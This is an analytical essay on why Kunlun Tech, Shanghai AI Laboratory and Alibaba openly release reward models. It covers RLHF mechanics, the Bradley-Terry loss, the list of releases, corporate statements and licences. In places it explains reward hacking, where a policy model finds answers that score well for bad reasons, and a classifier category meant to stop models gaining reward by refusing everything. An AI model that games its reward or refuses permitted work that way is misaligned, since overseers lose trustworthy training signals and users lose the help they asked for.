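# Why Kunlun Tech, Shanghai AI Lab and Alibaba openly release reward models

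## What reward models are, and what the three organisations have released

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores in training and sometimes to pick the best of several answers. Most leading American laboratories keep their reward models private. Since 2024, three Chinese organisations have published theirs as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, though the training data and code may not be released. They are Kunlun Tech (through its Skywork team), Shanghai AI Laboratory (mainly through its InternLM team) and Alibaba (mainly through its Qwen team). Their reasons are not obvious, since a good reward model can improve a competitor's product as easily as its maker's.

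### How a reward model works

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers usually instill that tendency through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, producing a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on thousands or millions of these pairs. The language model being trained, called the policy model, then answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Paying people to grade every answer would be impractical, so developers use the reward model instead.

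The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy model's starting point. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the standard form of this penalty as β times the KL divergence between the policy model and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model only roughly approximates human judgement. Far from its starting point, a policy model tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

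Most reward models are themselves language models with a different last layer. Where an ordinary language model puts out a probability for every possible next word, the reward model puts out one number. To get from preference pairs to numbers, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

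probability = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives the chosen answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1, the gap is 1, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the model ranks the rejected answer higher, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's in proportion to the probability the model gave the wrong outcome (0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second), so it adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model still gets wrong.

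The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. In an example from the model card of Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the prompt asks for tips for better sleep. An answer with three sensible tips scores 0.63, and a sloppy one that recommends going to bed earlier, taking pills or watching television scores −1.64. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference of 2.27 gives a probability of about 0.91 that the first answer is better. People have proposed many refinements of the loss, but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them with the plain version and found that the plain version performed best.

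A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy model further. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Qwen reports that its mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 79.9 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the reward model Qwen2-Math-RM-72B chose among eight answers. A model with 7 billion parameters from the same family scored 75.1 with one answer per problem. The gain is real, but it takes more compute than the smaller model's size suggests, because the reward model has 72 billion parameters and must read all eight answers. In rejection sampling, which falls between best-of-N and RLHF, the developer keeps the high-scoring answers and uses them as training examples.

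Some training needs no reward model. With verifiable rewards, a fixed check scores each answer by testing whether the final number matches the answer key or the code passes its software tests. Dou and colleagues give the example of asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A rule-based check compares each answer with the correct figure, 3, while a conventional reward model has no answer key and must score each answer from what it has learned. Fixed checks are much harder to exploit, but Dou and colleagues point out that nobody can write such a rule for a good translation or a good short story. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for continuing to work on reward models. The spread of verifiable rewards may also make organisations more willing to publish, since keeping a reward model for mathematics secret is less valuable once rivals can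 train on answer keys.

### The three organisations

Kunlun Tech, the least known of the three in AI research, is a Beijing internet company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. It became known for online games and controls the browser maker Opera. Skywork is its AI brand, and the 2024 Skywork-Reward paper lists the affiliation "Skywork AI, Kunlun Inc."

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a publicly backed research institute that opened in 2020. It has no listed shares and does not depend on product sales, so its incentives differ from a company's. InternLM is its language-model team. AI45Research, a separate group at the lab, works on AI safety and has published its own reward models.

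Alibaba is a commerce and cloud-computing company based in Hangzhou, with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. Its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight language models, and its cloud business rents out computers that customers can use to run them. Several parts of the company have released reward models, and the Qwen team's motives may not apply to the others.

### The releases

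The table gives the main releases up to August 2026. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Release | Organisation | Date | Size | Base model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2024 | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | InternLM2-Chat-SFT | Scoring general answers in English and Chinese |
| Qwen2-Math-RM and Qwen2.5-Math-RM | Alibaba | August and September 2024 | 72B each | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Training mathematics models; best-of-N |
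| Skywork-Reward | Kunlun Tech | September 2024 | 8B, 27B | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Scoring general answers, with much mathematics and code |
| Process reward models: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Kunlun Tech; Alibaba | November 2024; January 2025 | 1.5B, 7B; 7B, 72B | Qwen2.5 family | Scoring single steps of a solution |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Shanghai AI Laboratory | January 2025 | 7B | InternLM-XComposer2.5 | Scoring answers about text, images and video |
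| Skywork-VL Reward | Kunlun Tech | May 2025 | 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Scoring answers about images, including long reasoning |
| WorldPM-72B | Alibaba | May 2025 | 72B | Qwen2.5 | A starting point for other people's reward models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Kunlun Tech | July 2025 | Eight models, 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Scoring general answers |
| POLAR | Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | 1.8B, 7B | InternLM2.5 architecture | Scoring an answer against a reference answer |
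| SafeWork-RM | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Autumn 2025 (probable) | 7B, 72B, 72B | Qwen2.5-VL | Judging safety, values and factual knowledge |
| RM-NLHF | Alibaba | January 2026 (paper) | 7B, 32B | Qwen | Comparing two answers with a written critique |
| SkyJM | Alibaba | August 2026 (paper) | 4B, 9B | Qwen3.5 | Comparing generated or edited images |

The InternLM and Qwen reward models were mostly built on in-house language models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studied five open reward models, and only InternLM2-7B-Reward was not based on Meta's Llama or a model from the French company Mistral. Kunlun had already published a language model of its own, but it built its general reward models on Llama, Google's Gemma and later Alibaba's Qwen. *Skywork-VL Reward* describes another Kunlun model with a Qwen base. AI45Research also started from Qwen. Both of the other organisations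 have therefore built on Alibaba's open weights, so the three are not simply rivals releasing separate products.

The training sets also differ greatly in size. Skywork-Reward was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, all from public sources, while InternLM trained InternLM2-Reward on 2.4 million pairs from human annotators and AI systems. For WorldPM-72B, Qwen used 15 million pairs, many of them from internet forums, and recommends further training on a smaller data set before use. For Kunlun's second generation, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs. People checked a small part, language models sorted the rest using those human labels as examples, and the team kept 26 million pairs. Skywork (2025) announced the eight resulting models on 4 July 2025.

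Unlike most reward models, POLAR starts its training without labels for which answer is better. It is given two answers from one language model and a third from a different one, and learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a mismatched pair. The loss is still Bradley-Terry, but the same-model pair takes the place of the preferred answer. A shorter second phase then trains POLAR on human rankings. In use, POLAR needs a reference answer and scores a candidate by how closely it resembles the reference in the respects that people care about.

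The SafeWork models began as parts of a training programme. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a language model for text and images and the "verifiers" that guided its reinforcement learning. The three published verifiers are learned models, so they can make mistakes that a fixed check cannot. The safety model sorts an answer into one of six categories, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal", so that a language model can't get good results by refusing everything. The value model can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict of "good" or "bad", or skip the reasoning and use the probability it assigns to the word "good" as a score. Judging by the age of the files, AI45Research probably uploaded the weights of *SafeWork-RM-Safety-7B* around the end of October 2025, about three months after the report.

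By 2026 Alibaba's researchers had largely turned to generative reward models, which write an assessment in words before they give a verdict. A model that chooses between two answers will often be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), of Alibaba's Qwen-Character Team, found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, even in some of the strongest models. To correct this, they reward a critique for agreeing with the main points of a human one. Tongyi-ConvAI's *RM-NLHF-Qwen-32B* is the larger of the project's two finished models.

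SkyJM appeared under the label skylenage-ai, which does not mention Alibaba, but two papers link it to the company. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), nearly all at Alibaba Group or its DAMO Academy, describe the same models with the same scores in *RubricRM*. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025), on a pair of mathematics benchmarks, lists Alibaba Group as its author. For each prompt, a SkyJM model first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. It then gives both images 0 to 4 points on every criterion and takes the weighted sum. An image with 4 points on a criterion of weight 0.7 and 2 points on one of weight 0.3 would score 3.4. Kan and colleagues had Google's closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro write the example rubrics for training.

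Two further Alibaba papers, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), propose ways of organising an evaluation. *Open Rubric System* criticises ordinary reward models for squeezing many human preferences into "a single opaque score", which invites reward hacking. Alibaba had been releasing models of this kind in 2024 and 2025. The criticism comes from one application team, which does not speak for the company, but if others there share it, the older models had become less valuable to keep.

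### Five explanations and what each predicts

The three organisations might release reward models to build their reputations, recruit staff, align with state policy or sell commercial products. Another possible explanation is that a reward model is a by-product of training a chatbot, and giving it away costs so little that they don't need much of a reason. These explanations can all be partly true, and the mix can differ between the organisations, so it is useful to look for evidence that would fit one explanation and count against the others.

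An organisation that releases reward models to build its reputation would probably aim at public benchmarks, above all RewardBench, the first public leaderboard for reward models, and put its rank in the first lines of every announcement. It would probably also put real effort into models that its own products do not need, and move on when a leaderboard no longer brings prestige. This motive should be strongest at Kunlun, which has the most to gain from being noticed, and weakest at Alibaba, where Qwen was already famous.

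Recruitment is harder to isolate as a motive, because whatever impresses a potential employee also impresses everyone else. Evidence specific to recruitment would be job advertisements attached to releases, new staff who name the models as a reason for joining, or outside users of the models who are later hired. Author lists are weak evidence. Two of POLAR's authors did their work as interns at Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they joined before the release and so cannot have come because of it.

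If state policy is driving the releases, they should come after official plans and echo their wording, and there should be a grant condition, a performance target or an official request for open models. The effect should be clearest at Shanghai AI Laboratory, given its state funding. Timing alone would prove little. A government that favours open-source AI in general gives organisations a reason to publish language models, but that doesn't explain why they would publish reward models in particular.

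Releasing a reward model for free can increase sales only if it leads users to a paid product. Alibaba has an obvious path, because a developer who adopts a Qwen reward model is likely to use Qwen language models with it and may then rent Alibaba's servers. A company with this motive would probably build on its own base models, direct users to its paid services, tell investors about adoption, and withhold whatever makes its paid models better. Kunlun's path is much less direct, since a reward model built on Llama or Gemma doesn't lead users to a Kunlun language model. Any commercial benefit would have to come through the brand, which makes a sales motive difficult to distinguish from a desire for reputation. Shanghai AI Laboratory has little to sell, so its releases should show almost no sign of a sales motive.

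If the by-product explanation is right, each reward model should have served its maker's own training first and been released later with little extra work. This fits InternLM2-Reward well. InternLM used it in the RLHF training of InternLM2-Chat, whose 7B and 20B versions appeared in January 2024, and published the reward models six months later. Qwen also built Qwen2-Math-RM-72B to guide the training of Qwen2-Math, and the SafeWork verifiers were used to train SafeWork-R1 before their release. The explanation fits Skywork-Reward badly, because Liu and colleagues present the reward models, built on other companies' base models, as the product. The second generation also took more work than a by-product should need, with eight rounds of data labelling and eight versions.

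The by-product explanation is incomplete even where it fits. American laboratories that train with RLHF also produce reward models as a by-product, and they mostly keep them private. A reward model that is easy to publish gives a laboratory one less reason to withhold it, but the laboratory must still see some benefit in releasing it, or at least no harm in a rival having it.

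## The reasons the developers give

All three organisations have said publicly why they open their models, but most of their explanations are about open models in general, not reward models. Many of the others explain only why a team built a reward model. That doesn't account for its release, since the American laboratories also build reward models but don't release them.

### Kunlun Tech

Kunlun's main public statement about reward models is a press release on Skywork-Reward-V2, which its Singapore subsidiary Skywork AI issued on 5 July 2025. Skywork begins by reporting that in nine months, users had downloaded its first reward models and their data more than 750,000 times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It adds that these downloads helped several "frontier models" do well on tests such as RewardBench. Since RewardBench tests reward models, these are presumably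 other people's reward models, trained on Skywork's data.

Skywork says it built a second generation because, when it compared 31 leading open reward models, it found that many had improved on RewardBench without improving on other benchmarks. It takes this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the models learned to do well on one test without getting better at the underlying task. The criticism is fair, although Skywork also cites RewardBench results as proof of its own influence.

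Most of Skywork's text is about performance. The smallest new model has 0.6 billion parameters and on average nearly matches the 27-billion-parameter model from 2024. Skywork treats this result as proof that its training data are good. It does not present the result as good news for people with little computing power, which would be a real argument for openness.

Skywork gives its reason for the release in two sentences near the end. It expects the work to advance open reward models and research on RLHF, and to "accelerate the prosperity of the open-source community". It describes the benefits to others but not to Kunlun.

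Skywork predicts that reward models, or broader "unified reward systems", will become the core of AI infrastructure and a "compass" that helps intelligent systems align with human values. This prediction is about how important reward models are, and it would apply equally to private ones. A company that took it literally might even keep its best reward models private, since core infrastructure is something companies charge for. The prediction makes more sense as a reason to pay attention to Skywork than as a reason to release reward models openly.

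In the next sentence, Skywork invites readers to try its "deep research AI workspace agents" at skywork.ai, which are commercial products that produce documents, slides and other office work. Skywork does not claim that the reward models helped to train these agents. The only connection is that people who come for a free model are also given the address of a product. Press releases often end this way, so this line is weak evidence of a commercial motive, but it is the only place in the announcement where Skywork mentions anything it might earn money from.

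Kunlun's researchers give narrower reasons in their papers. Liu and colleagues note that open reward models perform poorly on most benchmarks, and suspect that the preference data behind them are too narrow and too often labelled by machines. *Skywork-VL Reward* presents a single reward model meant to score both image understanding and reasoning about images. These are ordinary research motives, and they explain why the researchers built the models.

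Annual reports are a better place to look for a business reason, because companies write them for shareholders. Kunlun (昆仑万维 in Chinese) published its 2024 annual report, *2024 年年度报告*, in April 2025. A passage on building the open-source community cites the first Skywork reward models' leading RewardBench scores, nearly 700,000 downloads and strong recognition from users. Elsewhere, the report calls Skywork-Reward the best in the world and says that Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, officially recommended it as a reward model for mathematics. These passages suggest that management values the attention, but Kunlun does not explain why it released the models.

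Kunlun does explain some of its other releases. It says it opened the video model SkyReels-V1 to make AI-generated short dramas cheaper to produce and to help that market grow. Kunlun also runs DramaWave, a streaming platform for short dramas, so it has an obvious interest in more people making them. It gives a vaguer commercial reason for Skywork o1 Open, the family of reasoning models that includes its process reward models. Kunlun says that release lowered the technical barrier for the industry, drew in developers from around the world and furthered the commercial use of AI. Its passage on Skywork-Reward makes no similar argument. Since Kunlun evidently can describe the business case for an open model when it sees one, the omission is weak evidence against a sales motive for the general reward models.

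A table in the same annual report lists Kunlun's 14 main research and development projects, with the purpose of each and its expected effect on the company's future. They include language models, music generators, games and an iPhone browser, but no reward models. The first Skywork-Reward was most likely too small a project to list. If so, management would not have needed much of a business case to approve its release. The table covers 2024, so it can't show how Kunlun justified releasing the second generation, which was a larger effort.

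Kunlun doesn't mention open models where it discusses recruitment. It warns shareholders that a shortage of AI specialists could cause projects to fail. Its remedies are competitive pay, fair promotion, shares for key staff, training and a pleasant working environment. It credits its success in recruiting to its early move into AI, its research strength and its managers. Topping a leaderboard with a reward model would advertise that research strength, so recruitment could still be part of the motive, though Kunlun doesn't say so.

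A year later, in the summary of its 2025 annual report, 昆仑万维's *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026), Kunlun moved its reward models from the passage on openness to the discussion of its language models. It says there that Skywork-Reward-V2 set a standard for the industry and that the series had long led RewardBench. In the passage on openness, Kunlun repeats the previous year's slogan, 开源共享、技术普惠 (roughly "open-source sharing, technology for all"), and reports uploading 82 models and 14 datasets to Hugging Face since 2023. It singles out its SkyReels video models, with about 300,000 downloads, but does not name the reward models, although by its own figures people had downloaded them more than twice as often. By then Kunlun's strategy centred on short dramas, music and games, and a popular video model fits that strategy better than a popular reward model does.

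Kunlun also tells shareholders that Hugging Face named it among 16 leading Chinese organisations in open-source AI, along with Alibaba and Tencent. A company of Kunlun's size has an obvious reason to want to be listed with them, which supports a reputational motive for open releases in general. But Hugging Face recognised Kunlun for two image models, so the listing is little evidence of why it releases reward models.

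Unlike the general Skywork reward models, Skywork-VL Reward seems to be a tool that Kunlun built for its own use and then shared, which favours the by-product explanation. In the 2025 summary, Kunlun credits it with making Skywork-R1V 2.0, the company's own model for images and text, more stable and better at handling new tasks. Kunlun launched Skywork-R1V 2.0 in April 2025 and published the reward model in May.

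### Alibaba

Alibaba explains why it opens models in much more detail, though nearly all of its explanation is about language models. The Qwen team writes in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) that open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, the Mistral models and its own, have "democratized the access" to language models, so that more people can take part in research and build applications.

On the next page, the same paper describes filtering machine-written training data with two reward models, the published Qwen2-Math-RM-72B and what it calls "our proprietary general reward model". Wider access would be a stronger reason to publish the general model, which would be useful to far more people than the mathematics one. The wish to democratise access may be sincere, but the developers must have had another reason for choosing which of the two to release.

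Alibaba gives its reasons at greater length in *Why Open Weight?*, on its corporate website. Most small organisations cannot afford to train a language model with more than 100 billion parameters, so Alibaba pays for the training and lets others build on the result. Users can adapt an open model to their own industry and run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data in house. Outsiders can also inspect the model and find its faults.

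Several of the arguments Alibaba makes on this page would also apply to reward models, which the page does not mention. A reward model with 72 billion parameters is expensive to train too, although the cost argument is weaker for small reward models, which many university groups can train themselves. A developer who trains on confidential conversations would rather not send them to another company for scoring. The best argument may be inspection, because a reward model records what its maker wanted other models to do, and anyone with the weights can test which answers it scores highly.

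Alibaba offers its most capable models only through its own tools and Model Studio, its cloud service for using models over the internet. It says this is for safety, because on its own servers it can monitor use, enforce rules and respond quickly to new threats. It adds that keeping control of the best models "enables us" to make many others freely available, but doesn't explain how. Perhaps revenue from the paid models funds the free ones, or perhaps the free ones are those it considers safe enough to release. A company that wanted free models to attract customers to paid ones would adopt the same policy, so the safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate here.

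Alibaba's cloud executives have also argued publicly for openness. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Qwen was now open in every size and for every type of data (China Daily, *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI*, 2025). The newspaper described the company's goal as making AI easier to use and spreading it to more industries. Alibaba Cloud rents out computers, so wider use of AI should bring it business even when the model is free.

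That logic works less well for reward models. A retailer or a hospital might run a Qwen chatbot on rented machines, but it has little use for a reward model unless it trains language models of its own. Far fewer organizations do that, but they use a great deal of computing power, so a cloud company might still want their business.

The best Alibaba source on a reward model in particular is *WorldPM*, the paper behind WorldPM-72B. The researchers wanted to know whether reward models follow scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve with more data and parameters. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The ability to spot deceptive features in an answer improved steadily with scale. On questions of objective knowledge, only the larger models improved, and on matters of taste there was no clear trend.

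The researchers present WorldPM as a foundation that other people can train further on their own preference data. This implies a purpose for the release, since outsiders can do little with such a foundation unless they have the weights. According to the abstract, adding WorldPM to the team's internal RLHF training raised Qwen's scores on in-house evaluations by 4 to 8 per cent. Alibaba therefore published a model that was improving its own training at the time, and it evidently found the lost advantage acceptable. The researchers do not say in the abstract what Alibaba hoped to gain.

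### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Lab's InternLM team developed POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer against a reference. On its *POLAR* code page, the team says it provides the pre-trained weights so that researchers can "conveniently fine-tune" the model for their own purposes.

InternLM's release makes this believable. Both sizes of POLAR come in a finished version and a "base" version, which has had only the first phase of training, before any human rankings. A team that only wanted to announce a high score could have published the finished version alone. The base version is useful mainly to someone who wants to train it further, and InternLM supplies instructions for doing so with XTuner, its own training software. It also provides instructions for running POLAR with several other groups' software, and these take some work to write and maintain.

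The page's main training example uses POLAR to improve Qwen3-8B, a language model made by Alibaba. A company would have good reason to demonstrate its reward model on its own language model, as Qwen did with mathematics. It matters less to a public institute whose model improves, as long as people use the method. InternLM doesn't advertise anything for sale on the page, as one would expect if sales played almost no part in the laboratory's decision. It doesn't mention a government programme either, but software instructions are an unlikely place to mention one.

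InternLM does some academic self-promotion, calling POLAR "a significant breakthrough" and listing the paper's acceptance at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, in its news. Researchers can publish a paper without releasing the weights, but other groups are more likely to test, use and cite a method they can download. Helping other researchers and building an academic reputation are therefore almost the same activity for a laboratory like this one, and readers can't tell from its statements which matters more.

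### How much the statements can prove

A company can easily say that it wants to democratise AI or help the open-source community. A firm with purely commercial motives would say the same things as a generous one, so such statements barely help to tell the two apart. Silence about a motive is not much better as evidence, because a company that releases models to please officials or attract engineers has no obligation to say so.

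Statements deserve more weight when the speaker could be held liable for a false one. Kunlun's directors guarantee at the start of its annual report that the contents are true, accurate and complete, and they accept legal liability for this. That is a good reason to trust the download count, whether or not it reflects influence. The guarantee doesn't make a slogan like "technology for all" more credible, because no regulator could prove the slogan false. Skywork's admission that its new reward models are slightly worse on objective correctness than a few closed models, such as OpenAI's o-series, also deserves some trust because it hurts the company. It makes Skywork's other performance claims more credible, but it isn't evidence of why the company published the models.

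Another approach is to infer companies' motives from what they do rather than what they say. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, do this with an economic model estimated from Hugging Face data. In their model, the owner of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on) chooses how open to make it, and developers then choose which foundation model to use for their applications. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If so, owners who open their models must be expecting later benefits.

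If that is right, a company may truthfully name no immediate commercial benefit from a release and still be acting out of self-interest. The result may not carry over to reward models, however. They have far fewer users than foundation models, so the benefits of releasing one are probably smaller, but so are the costs, and a release that costs little enough needs no special explanation. Motives are also hard to infer from choices, because a developer who simply wanted to help other researchers would give up short-term profit too, and from the outside that could look just like a long-term investment.

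### Safety as a stated reason

Kunlun does not give safety as a reason for releasing its reward models, either in the press release or in the annual report passages about them. In the press release, Skywork lists safety as one of five areas in which the new models do well, along with correctness and resistance to being swayed by style. The "compass" passage comes closer, since it is about aligning AI with human values, but it describes what reward models might one day do and would apply equally to models that Kunlun did not release.

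Kunlun could have made the argument in the AI safety passage of its report for 2024, since a reward model can help train a language model to refuse dangerous requests. There the company promises to be "safe and compliant, transparent and controllable" and discusses data protection, harmful content and its work with regulators, but it mentions neither reward models nor open releases.

Alibaba cites safety as a reason for openness, but only for open models in general. It writes that public inspection helps people find weaknesses early and improves "alignment with human values". It also cites safety as a reason to keep its most capable models closed. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible if a company believes that risk grows with a model's abilities. But they don't settle whether a reward model should be open, since it can't answer a user's questions and is dangerous, if at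 all, mainly through what people train with it.

Qwen's choice of which reward models to release suggests that safety was not the deciding factor. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists truthfulness, harmlessness and freedom from bias among the labelling criteria for the reward model used in Qwen2.5's reinforcement learning. If Qwen had wanted to help others make their models safer, that model would have been the obvious one to release, but the reward models it had published by then were for mathematics. There is a reasonable case for keeping such a model private, because anyone with the weights can search for harmful answers that it scores highly. Safety researchers could use the same access to find and report those failures.

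InternLM comes nearest to a safety reason when it states that POLAR significantly reduces reward hacking, a central problem in alignment. But it lists this improvement under superior performance and generalisation, as a reason to use POLAR. One of the laboratory's SafeWork reward models, by contrast, has the sole purpose of judging whether an answer is safe. Publishing that model gives other people a safety tool, whatever AI45Research's reasons for releasing it.

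## What was released and what was kept back

Publishing a file takes work and may help a rival, so the files an organisation releases are better evidence of its motives than its statements. A complete release would include the weights, the preference pairs used in training, the training code and the instructions given to annotators on which answers to prefer. An outsider with only the weights can score answers or train the model further, but can't repeat the original training or easily find out where an odd preference came from.

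The weights of every model in the table are public. "None linked" means the team's paper or model page has no link to the item, though a copy may exist elsewhere.

| Release | Training data | Training code | Annotation instructions | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Kunlun) | All 80,000 or so pairs public | None linked; settings in the paper | No new labels; selection rules in the paper | Skywork Community License |
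| Skywork-Critic (Kunlun) | Mostly public; in-house labels not linked | None linked | None linked | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (Kunlun) | None linked | Only code for running the models | None linked | Skywork Community License |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Kunlun) | None linked | Only code for running the models | Outline in the paper | Apache 2.0 for four models, Llama licences for four |
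| InternLM2-Reward (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Closed | InternLM's general XTuner software | None linked | Free for research; application form for commercial use |
| POLAR (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | None linked | Code and settings for fine-tuning | None linked | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM and WorldPM-72B (Alibaba) | None linked | None linked | None linked | Qwen licence for the mathematics model |

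### The licences

Apache 2.0 is the least restrictive licence in the table. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, provided they keep the attribution notices. Alibaba's Qwen licence and Meta's Llama licence also allow free commercial use, but companies need permission if they have more than 100 million monthly users for Qwen or 700 million for Llama.

Kunlun wrote its own licence for its first models. On the model page, Skywork allows commercial use under that licence but asks users not to do anything that threatens national or societal security, and not to put the model into an internet service without a security review. Kunlun added no terms of its own to the second generation. Liu and colleagues release the four models built on Alibaba's Qwen3 under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Qwen3, and the four built on Llama under Meta's licences.

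InternLM also loosened its licence terms. InternLM2-Reward was free for researchers and companies, but companies were asked to fill in a form first. A year later InternLM released the code and weights of *POLAR-7B-Base* under Apache 2.0, which requires no form. Such a form gives the laboratory a list of companies that use its model, which would help a sales team, or a public institute that has to show its funders that industry uses its work. By 2025 neither Kunlun nor InternLM was using its licence to find out who its users were. This is only weak evidence against a sales motive, because a loose licence also brings in more users.

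### The first Skywork models

Kunlun's first release comes closest to being complete. Liu and colleagues started with about 378,000 preference pairs from seven public datasets and published a selection of about 80,000. The pairs already had labels, some from human annotators, some from GPT-4 and most from ArmoRM, another group's open reward model, so Kunlun's contribution was choosing which pairs to keep.

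The paper describes the selection in enough detail for others to repeat it. Most of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of datasets written by language models, and ArmoRM had scored both answers in each pair. Liu and colleagues averaged the two scores, then subtracted 0.05 or 0.1 if a weaker model had written the answers. They kept the top 30 per cent of pairs in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10 per cent of everything else. For safety, they used only pairs with adversarial prompts that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. Including the rest had worsened the model's general judgement more than it improved its judgement of safety.

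They also give the training settings: two passes through the data in batches of 128 pairs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger one. Because the base models were already public, a competent university group could use these settings to train something very similar.

Kunlun gave up little by publishing its selection, since the pairs were already public. Liu and colleagues say they used only public pairs so that others could reproduce and adopt the method without anyone's private data. A team that simply wanted the best reward model for its own chatbot would have no reason to limit itself this way. This suggests that Kunlun meant the project for the public from the start, which does not fit the by-product explanation.

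However, Kunlun may not have had much private data to leave out, which may be partly why it relied on public data. In September 2024 it also released two judge models that compare answers in words, and Skywork AI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* (2024) mentions some in-house human labels among their training data. There were only a few hundred, all in Chinese, and Skywork AI calls such labels very expensive to obtain. It links to the public part of the training data but not to these labels.

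Kunlun did keep back some of its later work. After the release, Liu and colleagues reviewed the 80,000 pairs again, by hand and with several language models, and cut them to 66,000. They then added 20,000 pairs from the Magpie material they had earlier thrown out. Models trained on this mixture scored 96.8 (27 billion parameters) and 95.5 (8 billion) on RewardBench. The best versions Kunlun published in 2024, which it had retrained after removing pairs that overlapped with the benchmark, scored 94.3 and 93.1.

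Liu and colleagues give two reasons for not releasing the stronger models yet. The models needed more testing in Kunlun's own RLHF pipeline, and it was unclear whether the higher scores came from better judgement or from overfitting to the benchmark. Both are good reasons, and a company that cared only about its RewardBench score would have published the models anyway. But Kunlun lost no prestige by waiting, because it already held first place, and it still got some of the credit by publishing the scores.

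The mention of an RLHF pipeline is also the best sign that Kunlun used these reward models in its own training, or at least planned to. This somewhat supports the by-product explanation, though Liu and colleagues don't say whether the published versions went through the same tests before release.

Kunlun was less cautious a year later. The second generation includes an experimental model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, trained partly on millions of pairs whose original labels had been reversed. Liu and colleagues lacked the money to check those reversed labels thoroughly, and they recommend the model only for research. Kunlun published it anyway. It scored 97.8 on RewardBench and beat every existing reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. Kunlun had held back a high-scoring model in 2024 because of doubts about it, but in 2025 it released this one with a warning. That looks more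 like a company seeking attention than one with a settled policy on caution.

### Did Kunlun publish SynPref-40M?

Kunlun does not appear to have published SynPref-40M, the collection of 40 million preference pairs behind the second generation. In their list of contributions, Liu and colleagues say they "release" the models, but only that they "collect and curate" the data. Skywork's press release links to the models, the code page and the paper. The code page has links to the eight models and instructions for running them.

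Liu and colleagues posted their results on the paper's Hugging Face page, where one reader asked whether they would open the dataset and another asked for the data or the pipeline's code. Neither had received a reply there by May 2026. The conference version of the paper, *Human-AI Curation Synergy* (2026), doesn't mention a data release in its abstract. Kunlun could have uploaded the pairs somewhere without announcing it, but that would be unusual, since the company announces most of its releases.

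Copyright was probably not the obstacle, since Liu and colleagues took all the original pairs from public datasets (over 40 sources) and say that the licences permit redistribution. They also keep a licence file, a list of sources and a guide for downstream users, which suggests they expected to share the data. The new labels may be harder to release, because they were produced partly with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and such companies often restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

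The collection's size wasn't much of an obstacle to releasing data either. In a test on an early version of the collection, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Kunlun could have published a sample of that size, less than four times as large as its 2024 dataset, and given other researchers much of the benefit.

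A more commercial explanation is that Kunlun may well have kept the next dataset because another team had used the first to outscore it. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. They list INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B among the models that other teams trained on Skywork's data, and it scored 95.1 on RewardBench, above Kunlun's own 94.3. Kunlun has never given this as a reason.

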